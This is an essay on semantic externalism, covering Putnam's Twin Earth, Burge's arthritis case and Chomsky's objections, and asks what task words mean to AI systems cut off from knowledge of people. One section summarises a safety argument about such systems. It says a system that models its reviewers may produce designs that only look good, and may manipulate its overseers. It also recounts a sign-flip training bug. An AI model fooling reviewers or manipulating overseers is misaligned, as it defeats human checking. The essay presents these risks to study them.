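# Semantic externalism and the meaning of task words given to restricted AI systems

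## Reference, shared use and AI systems kept ignorant of people

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the person who uses it, such as what things are in that person's surroundings, what experts know about those things, and how other speakers use the word. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge made the best-known arguments for the view in the 1970s, and both had human speakers in mind. The view also bears on a design that some AI safety researchers have proposed, in which an AI system works on a technical problem while knowing as little as possible about people.

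Suppose engineers want an AI system to find a treatment for elm disease. They give it genetics, plant physiology and fungicide chemistry, but leave out novels, newspapers, conversations and anything else from which it could learn what humans think or want. Someone still has to state the task, in words or in symbols that stand in for words. "Elm" is a word people use for certain trees. "Disease" and "treatment" are harder, because they presuppose that the tree's survival matters and the fungus's does not, and a system could end the disease by killing every elm. Do these words, inside such a system, mean what the engineers mean by them?

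### The terms

The *extension* of a word is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "elm" is the set of all elms. *Reference* is the relation between a word and what it stands for, so "elm" refers to elms. *Metasemantics* is the study of what gives a word its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) illustrates the difference between semantics and metasemantics with "bachelor". A semantic claim about the word is that it expresses the concept of an adult unmarried male. A metasemantic claim is that it does so because of certain habits of social coordination, historical events, or beliefs among English speakers.

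*Semantic internalism* is the view that what is inside the user settles a word's meaning, so two botanists in exactly the same inner state mean the same by "elm", whatever grows around them. Externalists deny this. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he held that his word "elm" still referred to elms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* includes an analogy from Donald Davidson. A patch of red skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, and an identical patch with another cause is not sunburn. Yet the sunburn itself is only on the skin. Similarly, a thought can be in the head even though part of what makes it a thought about elms is outside. If this also holds for machines, an engineer with a complete readout of an AI system's internal state could not tell from the readout alone what "elm" refers to in that system.

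The need to explain behaviour supports internalism. Oedipus married Jocasta because he thought of her as the queen of Thebes and not as his mother, and only the way he thought of her explains why he did. Some philosophers therefore distinguish a thought's *narrow content*, the part that depends only on the thinker's internal state, from a wide part that depends on the world. Predicting what the system will do to the elms requires the narrow part, whatever the word "elm" refers to.

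A *linguistic community* is the group of people whose shared use and mutual correction sustain a word's meaning, such as the foresters and gardeners who would object if someone called a hornbeam an elm. *Deference* is using a word with the meaning others give it and accepting their correction. If a gardener calls a tree an elm and is told it is a hornbeam, he defers by accepting that he was wrong rather than insisting that "elm" is what he calls it. *Social externalism* is the view that other people's usage helps determine what a speaker means.

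*From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement* (De Brabanter and Leclercq, 2023) distinguishes three things that speakers defer to. With "arthritis", they defer to a definition set by medical experts. With "water", they defer to the nature of the substance itself, and experts (future ones even more than present ones) serve only as proxies for it. With "game", there is no definition or hidden nature, and speakers defer to the usage of the whole community. Sometimes speakers don't defer at all, as when two parents who argue over whether their son is a "geek" may each be relying on a private understanding of the word. "Elm" seems to belong with "water", but "treatment", in the sense the engineers intend, looks much more like "game". This poses a difficulty for the elm system, which has plenty of access to the nature of trees but no access to how the community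 uses words.

Philosophers also dispute whether sharing a word's reference requires deference. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, separate *epistemic* deference (believing what experts say about elms) from *semantic* deference (wanting to refer to whatever the experts refer to by "elm"). They argue that epistemic deference is ordinary good sense and has nothing to do with how words get their meaning, and that semantic deference is unnecessary. Someone who mistakes religious gurus for the authorities on arthritis, and defers to them, still uses "arthritis" to talk about arthritis. They also reject the weaker requirement, which they find in Saul Kripke, that a speaker must at least intend to use the word with the meaning it has in the language. In their view, speakers share a word's reference because of the causal and historical connections between them.

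A system that has no notion of other people cannot intend to speak as they do. If that intention is necessary, the system's "elm" does not share its reference with the engineers' "elm", however much botany the system knows. But if Cappelen and Deutsch are right, the fact that the engineers put the word in the system may be enough of a connection.

### Why anyone would build such a system

The case for keeping AI systems ignorant of people comes from Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay for researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can reason across most domains about as well as a person. They use *human models* to mean, roughly, any representation inside an AI system of what people think, want or do. Most safety proposals rely on such models because human values are hard to write down, and it seems easier to let a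 system learn them from what people say, choose and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant give several reasons to be cautious about relying on them.

The argument Kumar and Garrabrant develop furthest concerns checking. Imagine that an AGI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and human reviewers find the design convincing. If the system knows about trains and nothing about reviewers, the design probably looks good because it is good. If it also has a model of the reviewers, the design may look good because the system used that model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a hundred draft designs are good and that all the good ones pass review. If one bad draft in ten also passes, 50 of the 55 approved designs are good, or 91 per cent. If the system has learned what impresses reviewers and eight bad drafts in ten pass, only 50 of the 90 approved designs are good, or 56 per cent.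 In both cases, the reviewers see a design they like. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a student who studies past tests with one who studies the material, and they say the reviewers have lost an *independent audit*. They admit that leaving out human models does not remove the problem, because engineers who repeatedly reject bad designs and debug the system are themselves selecting for designs that fool them. But that pressure is weaker, because it acts only between versions of the system and not at every step of its search.

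A bug in a system that knows a lot about human preferences can also make it go wrong in ways that depend on those preferences. The essay's toy example is a flipped sign in the objective. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in 2019, during an experiment in training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change accidentally reversed the signs of both the reward and a penalty that kept the text natural. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write only that, in fluent English, while the researchers slept. A sign error in the elm system would do harm by producing a more effective elm disease, but the disease would not be aimed at people.

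Knowledge of people also makes manipulation easier, since a system with a good psychological model can predict which mistakes an overseer is likely to make. If a system accurately encodes human values and cares about them, third parties can threaten what it cares about. Two further worries are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses under the name "mind crime". And a system that predicts goal-directed creatures might come to contain goal-directed parts of its own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds little risk.

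They don't regard any of this as decisive, and they openly acknowledge the drawbacks. It is unclear how to put a system without human models to good use, since a superb theorem prover does not by itself make the future go well. Explicit specifications tend to leave out things people care about, and nobody knows how to automate turning a vague wish into a correct specification without modelling the person who has the wish. Modelling humans may also be the best way to achieve high performance on many tasks. Even abstract tasks reveal something about people, because a transit system is for passengers and a collection of puzzles carries traces of whoever set them.

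Readers pressed this last point in the discussion beneath the essay. One objected that practically any *ontology*, any set of categories for dividing up the world, is implicitly human, with the possible exception of quantum field theory. For example, methods for limiting an AI's side effects have to group together states of the world that differ only in ways that don't matter, and people decide what matters. Another reader answered that the aim was to avoid particular hazards, not to remove every human trace. A standard of human-independence that only fundamental physics can meet is the wrong standard. The objector was only partly satisfied, and suspected that pushing hard against human modelling would leave any that remained implicit and difficult to detect.

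For the elm task, both of them seem right. "Elm" is a human category, and a system that had it would be no better at deceiving anyone. But to use "treatment" as the engineers do, the system needs to know that they want living trees, at a tolerable cost, without poisoned groundwater, and each of these is a piece of information about people. A third commenter made the point more generally, in terms of bits of information. Each bit halves the number of possible behaviours, so it takes many bits to pick out the behaviour people want, and a system with enough of them to be really useful already understands people well. In a public debate that Garrabrant took part in two years later, the main counter-argument was that humans who supervise a system's reasoning teach it about humans, so keeping it ignorant of people means giving up that supervision.

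Kumar and Garrabrant expected a system trained in a computer-generated virtual environment to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. The leading systems of 2026 instead learn from enormous amounts of human text. Restricted systems remain mainly a proposal, apart from narrow programs for games and formal mathematics.

### Three questions about a task word

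Asking whether the elm system "understands" its task combines three questions. The first is what fixes the reference of "elm", which could be samples, experts, communal usage, the designers' intentions, or the system's own internal state. The second is whether the system's word has the same reference as the engineers' word. The third is whether the system can apply the word correctly, treating an elm as an elm when it encounters one.

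Whether someone can apply a word is a separate question from whether they share it with other speakers. A distinction from Diego Marconi's 1997 book *Lexical Competence* helps keep the two questions apart. *Inferential competence* is the ability to relate words to one another, such as by giving definitions, finding synonyms, or concluding from "this is an elm" that it is a tree. *Referential competence* is the ability to connect words with things, such as by calling an elm "elm" or correctly answering whether there are any elms in the lane. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people have both, in different proportions for different words. For example, a zoologist may know far more about manatees than someone who has spent a lifetime among them, but be worse at spotting one.

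Some patients with brain damage lose referential competence but keep inferential competence, and others show the reverse. *Inferential and referential lexical semantic competence*, a review of this evidence, links the two abilities to at least partly different brain regions. But the two are not fully separate. According to *Referential and inferential production across the lifespan*, naming a thing from a picture and naming it from a definition ("animal from which we obtain honey") rely on similar neural substrates, and the tasks differ mainly in how the speaker arrives at the word. The philosophical point requires only that a speaker can have one ability without the other, which these patients show.

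Marconi's theory is about what individuals can do, so strictly it divides up the question of applying a word. It also helps with the question of sharing, because it clearly describes a speaker who has a word but cannot apply it to things in the world. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) gives the example of someone who knows something of what "aardvark" means but could not point one out. If externalists are right, that person's "aardvark" still refers to aardvarks. Conversely, a camera with an image classifier might sort elms from other trees without error, printing "class 7" for each elm, and not be using any community's word. Putnam and Burge both held, however, that a speaker who takes manatees for a kind of household appliance does not refer to manatees at all, so sharing a word's reference does require some minimum of correct belief.

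### Three ways of being cut off

"Ignorant of people" can mean several things, and the answers about fixing, sharing and applying vary with them.

A system might learn without any human data, from a simulator or a set of rules, as some Go engines do. Its task term is a symbol that its designers chose, and nothing in its training connects that symbol with anyone's usage. If the symbol refers to the same thing as a human word, either its designers intended it to or it tracks something in the simulator that happens to match the word's referent.

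A system might have *human text but no live contact*, meaning that it has read what people wrote but nobody replies to it. Text contains plenty of relations between words, and *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) locates the apparent difficulty for language models in the connections from words to the world. The elm system probably belongs in this category, whatever its designers intended, because raw measurements of trees do not contain the word "elm". If the system learned its biology from journals, it learned from human text, which includes the writers' classifications and their opinion that elms are worth saving. Editors could filter out much of this, but hardly all of it while keeping the word "elm".

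Or the system might have had *contact that ended at a date*. Engineers answered its questions and corrected its mistakes, then sealed it off. It took part in the practice that sustains the word, but that practice now continues without it. How much this matters depends on what speakers defer to. If the nature of the trees determines what "elm" refers to, later discoveries don't change the reference, and the sealed system merely has some outdated beliefs about elms. But if an expert definition determines what a task word refers to, experts can later change that definition, and the system will go on competently solving the problem that the old one described.

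## Putnam's cases: water, elms and gold

Whether later botany or botanists could change what a sealed system's "elm" refers to depends on what gave the word its reference. Putnam's 1975 essay gives two answers, one about the physical world and one about other speakers. He reached both by attacking an older theory of meaning.

### Two assumptions about meaning

The older theory separates a word's extension from its *intension*, which is roughly the concept that goes with the word. Putnam explains the difference with "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa, the two phrases are true of exactly the same creatures, so they have the same extension. Their intensions still differ, because the phrases obviously don't mean the same thing. Philosophers took it for granted that two terms with the same intension could never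 differ in extension, though Putnam remarks that nobody had ever argued for this.

He finds two assumptions at work:

(I) Knowing the meaning of a word is a matter of being in a certain psychological state.

(II) A word's intension determines its extension.

"Psychological state" has a restricted sense here. Jealousy is a psychological state in ordinary speech, but a man can't be jealous of his neighbour unless the neighbour exists. Putnam calls such states wide. A *narrow* state doesn't presuppose that anyone or anything exists except the person in it, and assumption (I) is about narrow states. Raatikainen (2020), in *In Defense of Semantic Externalism*, prefers a tidier definition from Timothy Williamson, on which a state is narrow if any exact internal duplicate of a person in that state must be in it too. Frege and Carnap thought of meanings as abstract objects rather than mental ones,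 but they still supposed that a person grasps such an object by being in the right psychological state.

Knowing that a word has one intension is a different state from knowing that it has another, so (I) implies that a speaker's total narrow state determines which intension she gives the word. Given (II), that intension determines the word's extension, so two speakers in the same narrow state must use the word with the same extension. If even one possible pair of speakers matched in narrow state but differed in extension, (I) and (II) couldn't both be true.

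### Twin Earth

To find such a pair, Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like this one. Some of its people speak English. The liquid in its lakes and rain looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is not H₂O. It has a long and complicated formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets. After analyzing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

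Putnam then moves the date back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew this chemistry. Oscar₁ lives on Earth and his counterpart, Oscar₂, lives on Twin Earth. They have the same beliefs about what they call "water", the same feelings and the same interior monologue. According to Putnam, Oscar₁'s word was nevertheless true of H₂O and Oscar₂'s of XYZ, just as their descendants' words would be in 1950. Their narrow states match but the extensions of their words differ, so either (I) or (II) is false.

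The argument depends on that claim about 1750. Someone could say that "water" was then true of both liquids, and that chemists narrowed it later. Putnam's answer starts from how people teach the word. A speaker points at a glass and says "this is water". She assumes that it is the same liquid as most of what she and those around her have called "water", and if it turns out to be gin, she will take back what she said. If her assumption is right, she has set a standard by which being water means being the same liquid as the one in the glass. Whether something is the same liquid is a theoretical question that may take any amount of research to settle, and further research can overturn the answer. An Englishman of 1750 who landed on Twin Earth would have called XYZ "water", and he would have been wrong by his own standard.

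Putnam makes this precise by comparing two readings of the lesson, using the notion of a possible world, or a way things could have been:

(1′) For every world W and everything x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff the speaker calls "this" in W.

(2′) For every world W and everything x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff the speaker calls "this" in the actual world.

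On (1′), "water" works like "the local drink", and if the lakes had contained XYZ, XYZ would have been water. Putnam holds that speakers intend (2′), on which "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around here. Like "here" and "I", the word therefore depends on where its users are. It also follows that if water is H₂O, there is no possible world in which water is something else, although chemists can imagine finding out that they had the formula wrong.

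Twin Earth doesn't show which of the two assumptions to abandon. A philosopher could keep (I), give up (II), and say that "water" has the same meaning on both planets with a different extension on each. People already say this about "I", which has one meaning and picks out a different person in each mouth. By Putnam's account David Lewis took this route. Putnam himself kept (II), gave up (I), and concluded that "meanings" just ain't in the head. (Burge later extended the argument from words to thoughts.)

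A literal-minded reader may object that human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar₂ can't be an exact duplicate of Oscar₁. Raatikainen retells a version by Kim Sterelny that avoids this problem. In it, the twins have the same psychology but different biochemistry, and each planet's liquid tastes foul and is poisonous to the other planet's inhabitants. Readers of this version should feel little temptation to say that "water" referred to both liquids all along.

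### Aluminium, elms and gold

In 1750 no one could have told the two liquids apart, but Putnam's next case involves two metals that experts can distinguish. He supposes that only an expert can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones, though he admits he has no idea whether this is true. On Twin Earth molybdenum is the common metal, pans are made of it, and the two names are switched, so "aluminium" there names molybdenum. Two ordinary cooks, one on each planet, may be in the same psychological state when they talk about their "aluminium" pans, yet they are talking about different metals. A metallurgist from either planet could quickly discover the difference, so each community already has the knowledge that separates the two extensions, even though the cooks don't.

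Putnam could not tell elms from beeches. His concept of each was the same, that of a common deciduous tree, yet the two words differ in extension. This example needs no second planet, and it is a stronger objection to the older theory than the water case because the same speaker has both words. If meaning were just the concept, Putnam's "elm" and "beech" would be synonyms. That is his main reason for counting extension as part of meaning. He accepts the odd result that someone who speaks English and German may not know that "beech" and "Buche" are exact synonyms, if he learned them separately.

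Several internalists have replied that Putnam only partly understands "elm". Raatikainen thinks this is irrelevant, because the issue is whether someone with a partial understanding can still refer to elms. He gives the example of someone who asks a friend what elm leaves look like. The question seems to be only about elms, and the friend would be wrong to answer it by describing beech leaves.

Putnam uses gold in two ways in the essay. One is to illustrate how a community divides work. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can tell whether a ring is really gold. Everyone to whom gold matters has to learn the word, but hardly anyone needs to learn the test, because the rest can ask someone who knows it.

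Gold also shows that reference can stay the same while knowledge improves. Archimedes would have applied *chrysos*, the Greek word for gold, to a piece of metal that no ancient Greek test could distinguish from gold but a modern laboratory could. Putnam says he would have been mistaken. On the rival view, *chrysos* meant whatever passed the tests of the day, so Archimedes was right and the word's meaning has changed with every improvement in testing. Putnam replies that the piece would have behaved differently from the other pieces he called *chrysos* in some experiment, perhaps by separating into two metals when melted. If Archimedes had watched such an experiment, he would have conceded that the piece might not be gold, without needing any modern theory. Raatikainen adds, from a later essay by Putnam, that Archimedes did wonder whether something could pass all the standard tests and still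 not be gold, which would have made no sense if passing the tests were all there was to being gold.

Putnam holds that a community requires anyone who uses a word to know at least its *stereotype*, a conventional idea of what the thing is like. Someone who points at a snowball and asks if it's a tiger doesn't know the stereotype of a tiger. English speakers must know that tigers have stripes, but they needn't know the shape of an elm leaf, though Putnam imagines a people who require everybody to be able to tell elms from beeches. A stereotype can also be false. Putnam writes that gold's stereotype includes being yellow, although pure gold is nearly white and gets its yellow colour from copper. Pure gold is in fact yellow, so Putnam's belief was false, but it was still a belief about gold.

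Putnam ends by proposing a standard form for describing a word's meaning. For "water", the entries are its grammar (mass noun), its broad categories (natural kind, liquid), its stereotype (colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching) and its extension (H₂O, allowing for impurities). The first three entries describe what a competent speaker knows, while the extension is included even if she doesn't know it.

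### Samples, experts and a system on its own

In these cases, something outside a speaker fixes reference in two ways. One is physical and consists of samples and the relation of being the same liquid, metal or species as the samples. The other is social. Some speakers know the *criteria*, the ways of recognising the thing, and the rest rely on them. Putnam calls this social arrangement the *division of linguistic labour*. He hypothesises that every linguistic community has at least some terms whose criteria only some users know, and that the other users depend on structured cooperation with those who know them, though he leaves open whether very small and simple societies might be exceptions. He thinks some words, such as "chair", don't need this cooperation. Putnam compares the words that do need it to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, whereas earlier philosophers had thought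 of all words as being like hammers, which one person can use.

In 1750 there were no experts on water, on Earth or on Twin Earth, yet "water" on Earth already referred to H₂O. So samples can fix a word's reference without experts. Today "water" has both samples and experts, because chemistry has since produced people who can tell water from its imitations. Putnam mentions that the 1750 case could be described as a division of labour across time, with Oscar₁ relying on chemists who weren't yet born, but he doesn't pursue the idea. Raatikainen holds instead that reference depends on the earlier speakers from whom a person got the word, and that today's experts have no special role in it.

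The difference between the two mechanisms matters in practice for a system working alone, because a term whose reference is fixed by a sample can keep that reference wherever the sample is taken. Suppose the elm system's designers seal it in a laboratory with a rack of elm cuttings, some sequencing equipment and no access to foresters, and label every cutting with an arbitrary symbol, say K7. If Putnam is right about 1750, K7 can still refer to elms, provided something makes it apply to whatever is the same kind of tree as the cuttings. The system could even discover that it had misclassified a tree by comparing it with the cuttings, much as Archimedes could have discovered a mistake about his piece of metal.

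Suppose the designers supply only what Putnam himself knew, that an elm is a common deciduous tree. Nothing the system has been given distinguishes elms from beeches. If its word refers to elms at all, it does so because of people outside the laboratory, and the system needs some link to them. It is unclear how strong that link must be. Putnam says that the state of the speaker's linguistic community fixes the extension, but he had no reason to ask whether a sealed program belongs to such a community. On Raatikainen's view, as on Cappelen and Deutsch's, it may be enough that the word came from the engineers. Putnam's phrase "structured cooperation" seems to require more than that. Even if the reference does carry over, the system cannot find out which trees its word refers to, whereas Putnam's ignorance of elms was harmless largely because he could have asked someone before acting on it.

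The rack of cuttings also has a problem, because any sample belongs to many kinds at once. A cutting from a field elm is a field elm, an elm, a woody plant and a host for a fungus. Philosophers call the problem of saying which of these kinds a word refers to the *qua problem* (Latin *qua*, "as"). Raatikainen recommends a solution by Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, in which the people who introduce a term use a range of samples, a range of *foils* (things they don't want the term to cover) and some properties that regularly occur together. They guess that one underlying structure helps to cause all of those properties, and if they guess wrong, the term may refer to nothing. So the elm system would also need cuttings of beech and hornbeam labelled as not elm, and a person would have to choose them.

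A sample protects a word's reference against false beliefs, but it offers less protection if someone swaps the sample itself. Peter Unger devised a family of counterexamples in which the environment changes without anyone noticing. Suppose aliens replaced all the water on Earth with XYZ one night. A hundred years later, it seems more natural to say that the reference of "water" had switched at some point than that the word still referred only to H₂O. Raatikainen accepts this and explains it with Michael Devitt's idea of *multiple grounding*, on which a word is tied to the world by its first use and by every later occasion when someone applies it to a thing in front of them. If a careless technician restocked the rack with zelkovas, which are relatives of the elm, and the system worked on those for years, K7 might eventually refer to zelkovas.

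### The same in what respect?

The argument so far has relied on the relation "same liquid as" with little explanation. Putnam defines two things as the same liquid if both are liquids and they agree in important physical properties. He then adds that "importance is an interest-relative notion", which looks like a large concession.

Putnam says the important properties are normally structural ones, to do with what a thing ultimately consists of and how its parts fit together. But which properties are important depends on people's interests. In one conversation "water" means chemically pure water, and in another it means the stuff in Lake Michigan. People may even call XYZ "water" if they are using it as water. If explorers found animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had a silicon-based chemistry, whether they were tigers would depend on the context. Putnam claims only that the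 structural sense is the predominant one.

Hensel, in *Watered Down Essences and Elusive Speech Communities*, uses Putnam's concession against him. If "water" has many senses, and interests decide which properties count, then its extension is H₂O only in the sense where structure matters. Hensel says that, for all anyone knows, the word may have started out meaning something like a colourless, tasteless, odourless liquid that quenches thirst, and in that sense XYZ would be water.

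Jade is a real example of one word covering two structures. The word applies to both jadeite, a compound of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron. The two have much the same texture, and Putnam accepts that both are jade. He also accepts that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. So his verdict on XYZ depends on which substances were around when people were using the word, as well as on the chemistry. If the samples turn out to have no common structure, he says, the word's application depends on their superficial features. He thinks this is true of some diseases, whose typical cases share only a cluster of symptoms, unlike those of tuberculosis, which share a cause.

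In heavy water, deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, replaces ordinary hydrogen. Heavy water freezes at nearly 4°C, and an animal that drinks enough of it will die. Raatikainen allows that there may be no determinate answer to whether borderline cases like this count as water, or that convention may settle them, but he is more persuaded by Robin Hendry's argument that there are principled reasons to count heavy water as water. He thinks the question doesn't matter much, because Putnam's argument needs only one clear case, and Putnam stipulated that XYZ is radically different from water in its underlying structure.

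Other philosophers think the problem is not limited to borderline cases. In *No, water (still) doesn't have a microstructural essence*, Häggqvist (2022) argues that externalism about natural-kind terms requires each kind to have a microscopic essence and, mostly on empirical grounds, that water has none. McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, points out that Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's belief in essences, and argues that this left Putnam unable to support his own verdict on Twin Earth or to say in general what makes two samples the same substance. According to *Water is not H2O*, externalists have often assumed that everyday kinds correspond to scientific ones, and this assumption allows them to say that chemists discover the extensions of ordinary words.

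The relativity to interests does not seem to rescue assumption (I). Suppose Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ have the same interests, and both care about what a liquid consists of. Their words still refer to different liquids, because the liquids around them differ in composition. The argument needs only one context in which hidden structure matters, and even its critics can usually grant that. Relativity to interests does, however, undermine the idea that a sample is all a solitary system needs. The system can carry the sample with it, but somebody has to specify the respect in which other things must be the same. Siberian elms, for example, are much more resistant to Dutch elm disease than European ones. A system that deals only with infection might reasonably sort trees by susceptibility and leave Siberian elms out of K7, whereas a botanist would include them. Sequencing the cuttings more thoroughly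 would not show the system which grouping its designers had in mind.

### The objection from tea

The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now," with Twin Earth as the turning point. The best-known holdout is the linguist Noam Chomsky, who thinks that human minds generate meanings and that the meanings stay inside them. He denies that "water" has an extension.

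Chomsky (1995), in *Language and nature*, compares two cups. He fills the first from the tap and dips a tea bag in it, which makes it a cup of tea. He fills the second from a tap whose reservoir has had tea dumped in it, perhaps as a new kind of purifier. He holds that the second cup contains water, even if a chemist can't distinguish its contents from the first cup's. If so, no chemical formula gives the extension of "water", even with a generous allowance for impurities.

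Pietroski, in *Semantic Internalism*, supports this with measurements. The water from his own well is about 99.4 per cent H₂O. Tea is 99.7 per cent and diet cola 99.54, so both are closer to pure H₂O than his well water. Average sea water, at 96.5 per cent, contains less H₂O than espresso and only slightly more than Bud Light. If some impurities matter more than others, then what counts as water depends on people's purposes and where the liquid came from.

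Pietroski's explanation is that "water" is *polysemous*, meaning it has a family of related uses. "Book" is a clearer example, since a book can be too heavy to carry as a physical object and well reviewed for its content. He suggests that a word's meaning is an instruction to fetch a concept from a certain address in the mind, where several related concepts may be stored. One of the concepts stored for "water" may well be the chemist's, which applies only to H₂O. Pietroski therefore accepts that people can use "water" in the way Putnam describes, but denies that this use defines the word. He imagines a planet where all the mud happens to have the same molecular structure, and asks why scientists from there couldn't call our mud "mud" when they visited Earth, even though its composition varies.

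Pietroski also objects to Putnam's logic. Twin Earth shows that nothing can both be in the head and determine extension. Concluding that meanings aren't in the head requires the further assumption that meanings determine extensions, and Pietroski finds no argument for this in Putnam's essay. He considers Putnam's verdict on XYZ a hypothesis about "water" rather than a datum. Chomsky does not accept that speakers with very different ideas about water refer to the same thing because each of them intends to follow the experts. *Mind Language and the Limits of Inquiry*, an essay on Chomsky's philosophy, reports that he attacked that proposal and its variants in many places.

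The externalist reply is that the details of "water" don't matter. Raatikainen argues that externalism needs only one possible case in which everything seems the same to two speakers but they are talking about different things. To rule out every such case, one would have to hold that two substances can't differ unless someone can observe the difference, and he considers that sort of empiricism dead. He also argues that if "water" had been true of both H₂O and XYZ until chemists came along, they can't have discovered the composition of water as people then understood it. He finds it more plausible that the word kept its extension and people learned something about the stuff. He doesn't pursue the option of giving up the assumption that meaning determines reference, and suspects that doing so would make the dispute largely verbal.

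This argument works well against people who think that "water" used to have a wider extension, but less well against Pietroski, who doesn't give the word an extension at all. Raatikainen may be right that the remaining disagreement is partly about the word "meaning". Both sides can agree that when a chemist says "water" in a laboratory, what she is talking about depends on the liquid in front of her as well as on her state of mind. They disagree about whether that settles anything about the same word when someone uses it in a kitchen.

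Suppose the engineers tell the elm system to give the saplings water, and the word applies to any H₂O with up to 6 per cent impurities. Distilled vinegar then counts as water, because it is 94.78 per cent H₂O. A limit of 4 per cent excludes the vinegar but allows sea water, and either would kill the trees. A limit of half of one per cent still allows diet cola but excludes what comes from Pietroski's well.

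## Burge's cases: arthritis and sofas

Externalists about "water" can argue about a chemical formula, but many of the words people use to state tasks have no such formula. "Arthritis", for example, covers a mixed group of diseases that have different causes but all inflame the joints. In 1979 Tyler Burge used this word to argue that a community's habits help determine what one of its members is talking about and what he believes.

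### A patient with a pain in his thigh

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) builds the argument in three steps. In the first, a man has had arthritis for years. He knows it is worse in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that there are several kinds of arthritis. He also believes it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this can't be right, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, which the man could have found in any dictionary. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

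In the second step, Burge imagines the same man in a different community. From birth until he speaks to the doctor, everything that happens to his body is the same, and he has the same pains and hears and reads the same words. The only difference is that doctors, dictionaries and informed laypeople around him also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. To make it believable that the man's history is the same in both communities, Burge supposes that he picked up the word from casual conversation or reading, and never came across anything for or against applying it to the thigh.

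In the third step, Burge concludes that this second man probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all, not even the belief that his father had it. His word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, since it is true of many other things, and he has no other word that does. His beliefs are about a wider category, which later philosophers call "tharthritis". He is therefore right when he tells the doctor that he has "arthritis" in his thigh, while the first man is wrong when he says the same words about the same pain. Since the two men match internally, Burge attributes the difference in their beliefs to the people around them.

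Mohan Matthen, reviewing Burge's essays for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains why Putnam's treatment of "water" does not extend to "arthritis". Suppose someone tries to introduce a word for North American water alone by pointing at a glass of it and saying "stuff like that". The word will apply to all water, because water elsewhere is the same natural kind. Arthritis has no such natural unity, so a definition has to determine what the word applies to, even when a patient using the word doesn't know the definition. Cuttings might therefore be enough to give the sealed elm system a word for elms, but examples of arthritic finger joints would not show it whether "arthritis" also covers ailments of the thigh.

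Burge later gave the argument a general form, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* sets out. Someone can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about it. We can imagine surroundings in which his mistaken beliefs would be true, because the things around him are of a slightly different kind that he can't tell apart from the original. There, he would not be thinking about the original kind. The main premise is only that people don't know everything about what they refer to, which may be why few philosophers now reject the conclusion.

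### Giving way to the doctor

When the doctor corrects him, the patient accepts that he was wrong about his thigh, and this is important evidence about what he meant by "arthritis". If he had been using the word for an ailment of joints or thighs, he would have had no reason to accept the correction. He could have replied that the doctor used the word differently and that his thigh still had the ailment he meant.

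This counts against the reply that the patient has a private concept of arthritis and that his belief is true when understood in terms of it. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, accepts that an internalist can consistently read the case this way, since Burge's thought experiments are not deductive proofs. But she thinks the consequences are too serious to accept. People differ slightly in how they apply most words to borderline cases. If each of them has a private concept, two patients who would both say "arthritis is painful" usually don't share a belief, and psychologists lose generalisations that cover them both.

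Another reply is that the patient is mistaken only about a word, because he really believes that "arthritis" is the name for the ailment in his thigh. He probably does believe that, but that belief alone doesn't explain why he was afraid for his leg and went to the doctor.

Sorgiovanni (2019), in *Wittgensteinian content-externalism*, reports a subtler objection from Glock and Preston. They agree that people would ordinarily say the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh, but claim that people asked exactly what he believes would say something like "some rheumatoid inflammation in his thigh". If that is his belief, it is hard to explain what he gives up when the doctor corrects him, since he may well go on believing it.

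Donald Davidson offers a similar case, in which he thinks that only calcium deposits cause arthritis. A doctor who is told only that Davidson believes Carl has arthritis might draw the wrong conclusion, so a careful reporter would add that Davidson thinks arthritis must come from calcium deposits. Davidson concludes from the need for this addition that the first report was not quite right. But the addition also reports what Davidson thinks about arthritis, so it seems to supplement the first report rather than withdraw it.

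Accepting correction is good evidence of what the patient meant, but the correction does not have to happen. Burge remarks that the patient could have dropped dead as soon as he voiced his fear. The two men would still have had different beliefs, although nobody had corrected either of them. They are equally ready to accept correction, but the correction each community would have given is different. If Burge is right, the same applies to an AI system that is sealed off before anyone has corrected it and keeps working, so its isolation does not by itself make its words private.

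### One classifier in two communities

Suppose a hospital trains a program to label patients' records and then seals it. Every training record labeled "arthritis" concerned a joint, and no training record mentioned thighs. The program then labels 100 records in a new batch "arthritis". Sixty describe inflamed joints, and forty describe rheumatoid complaints of the thigh.

Of the 100 flags, 40 are errors in a community where "arthritis" applies only to joints, and none are errors in a community with the wider usage. Yet the program's code, internal activity and list of flagged records are identical in the two communities.

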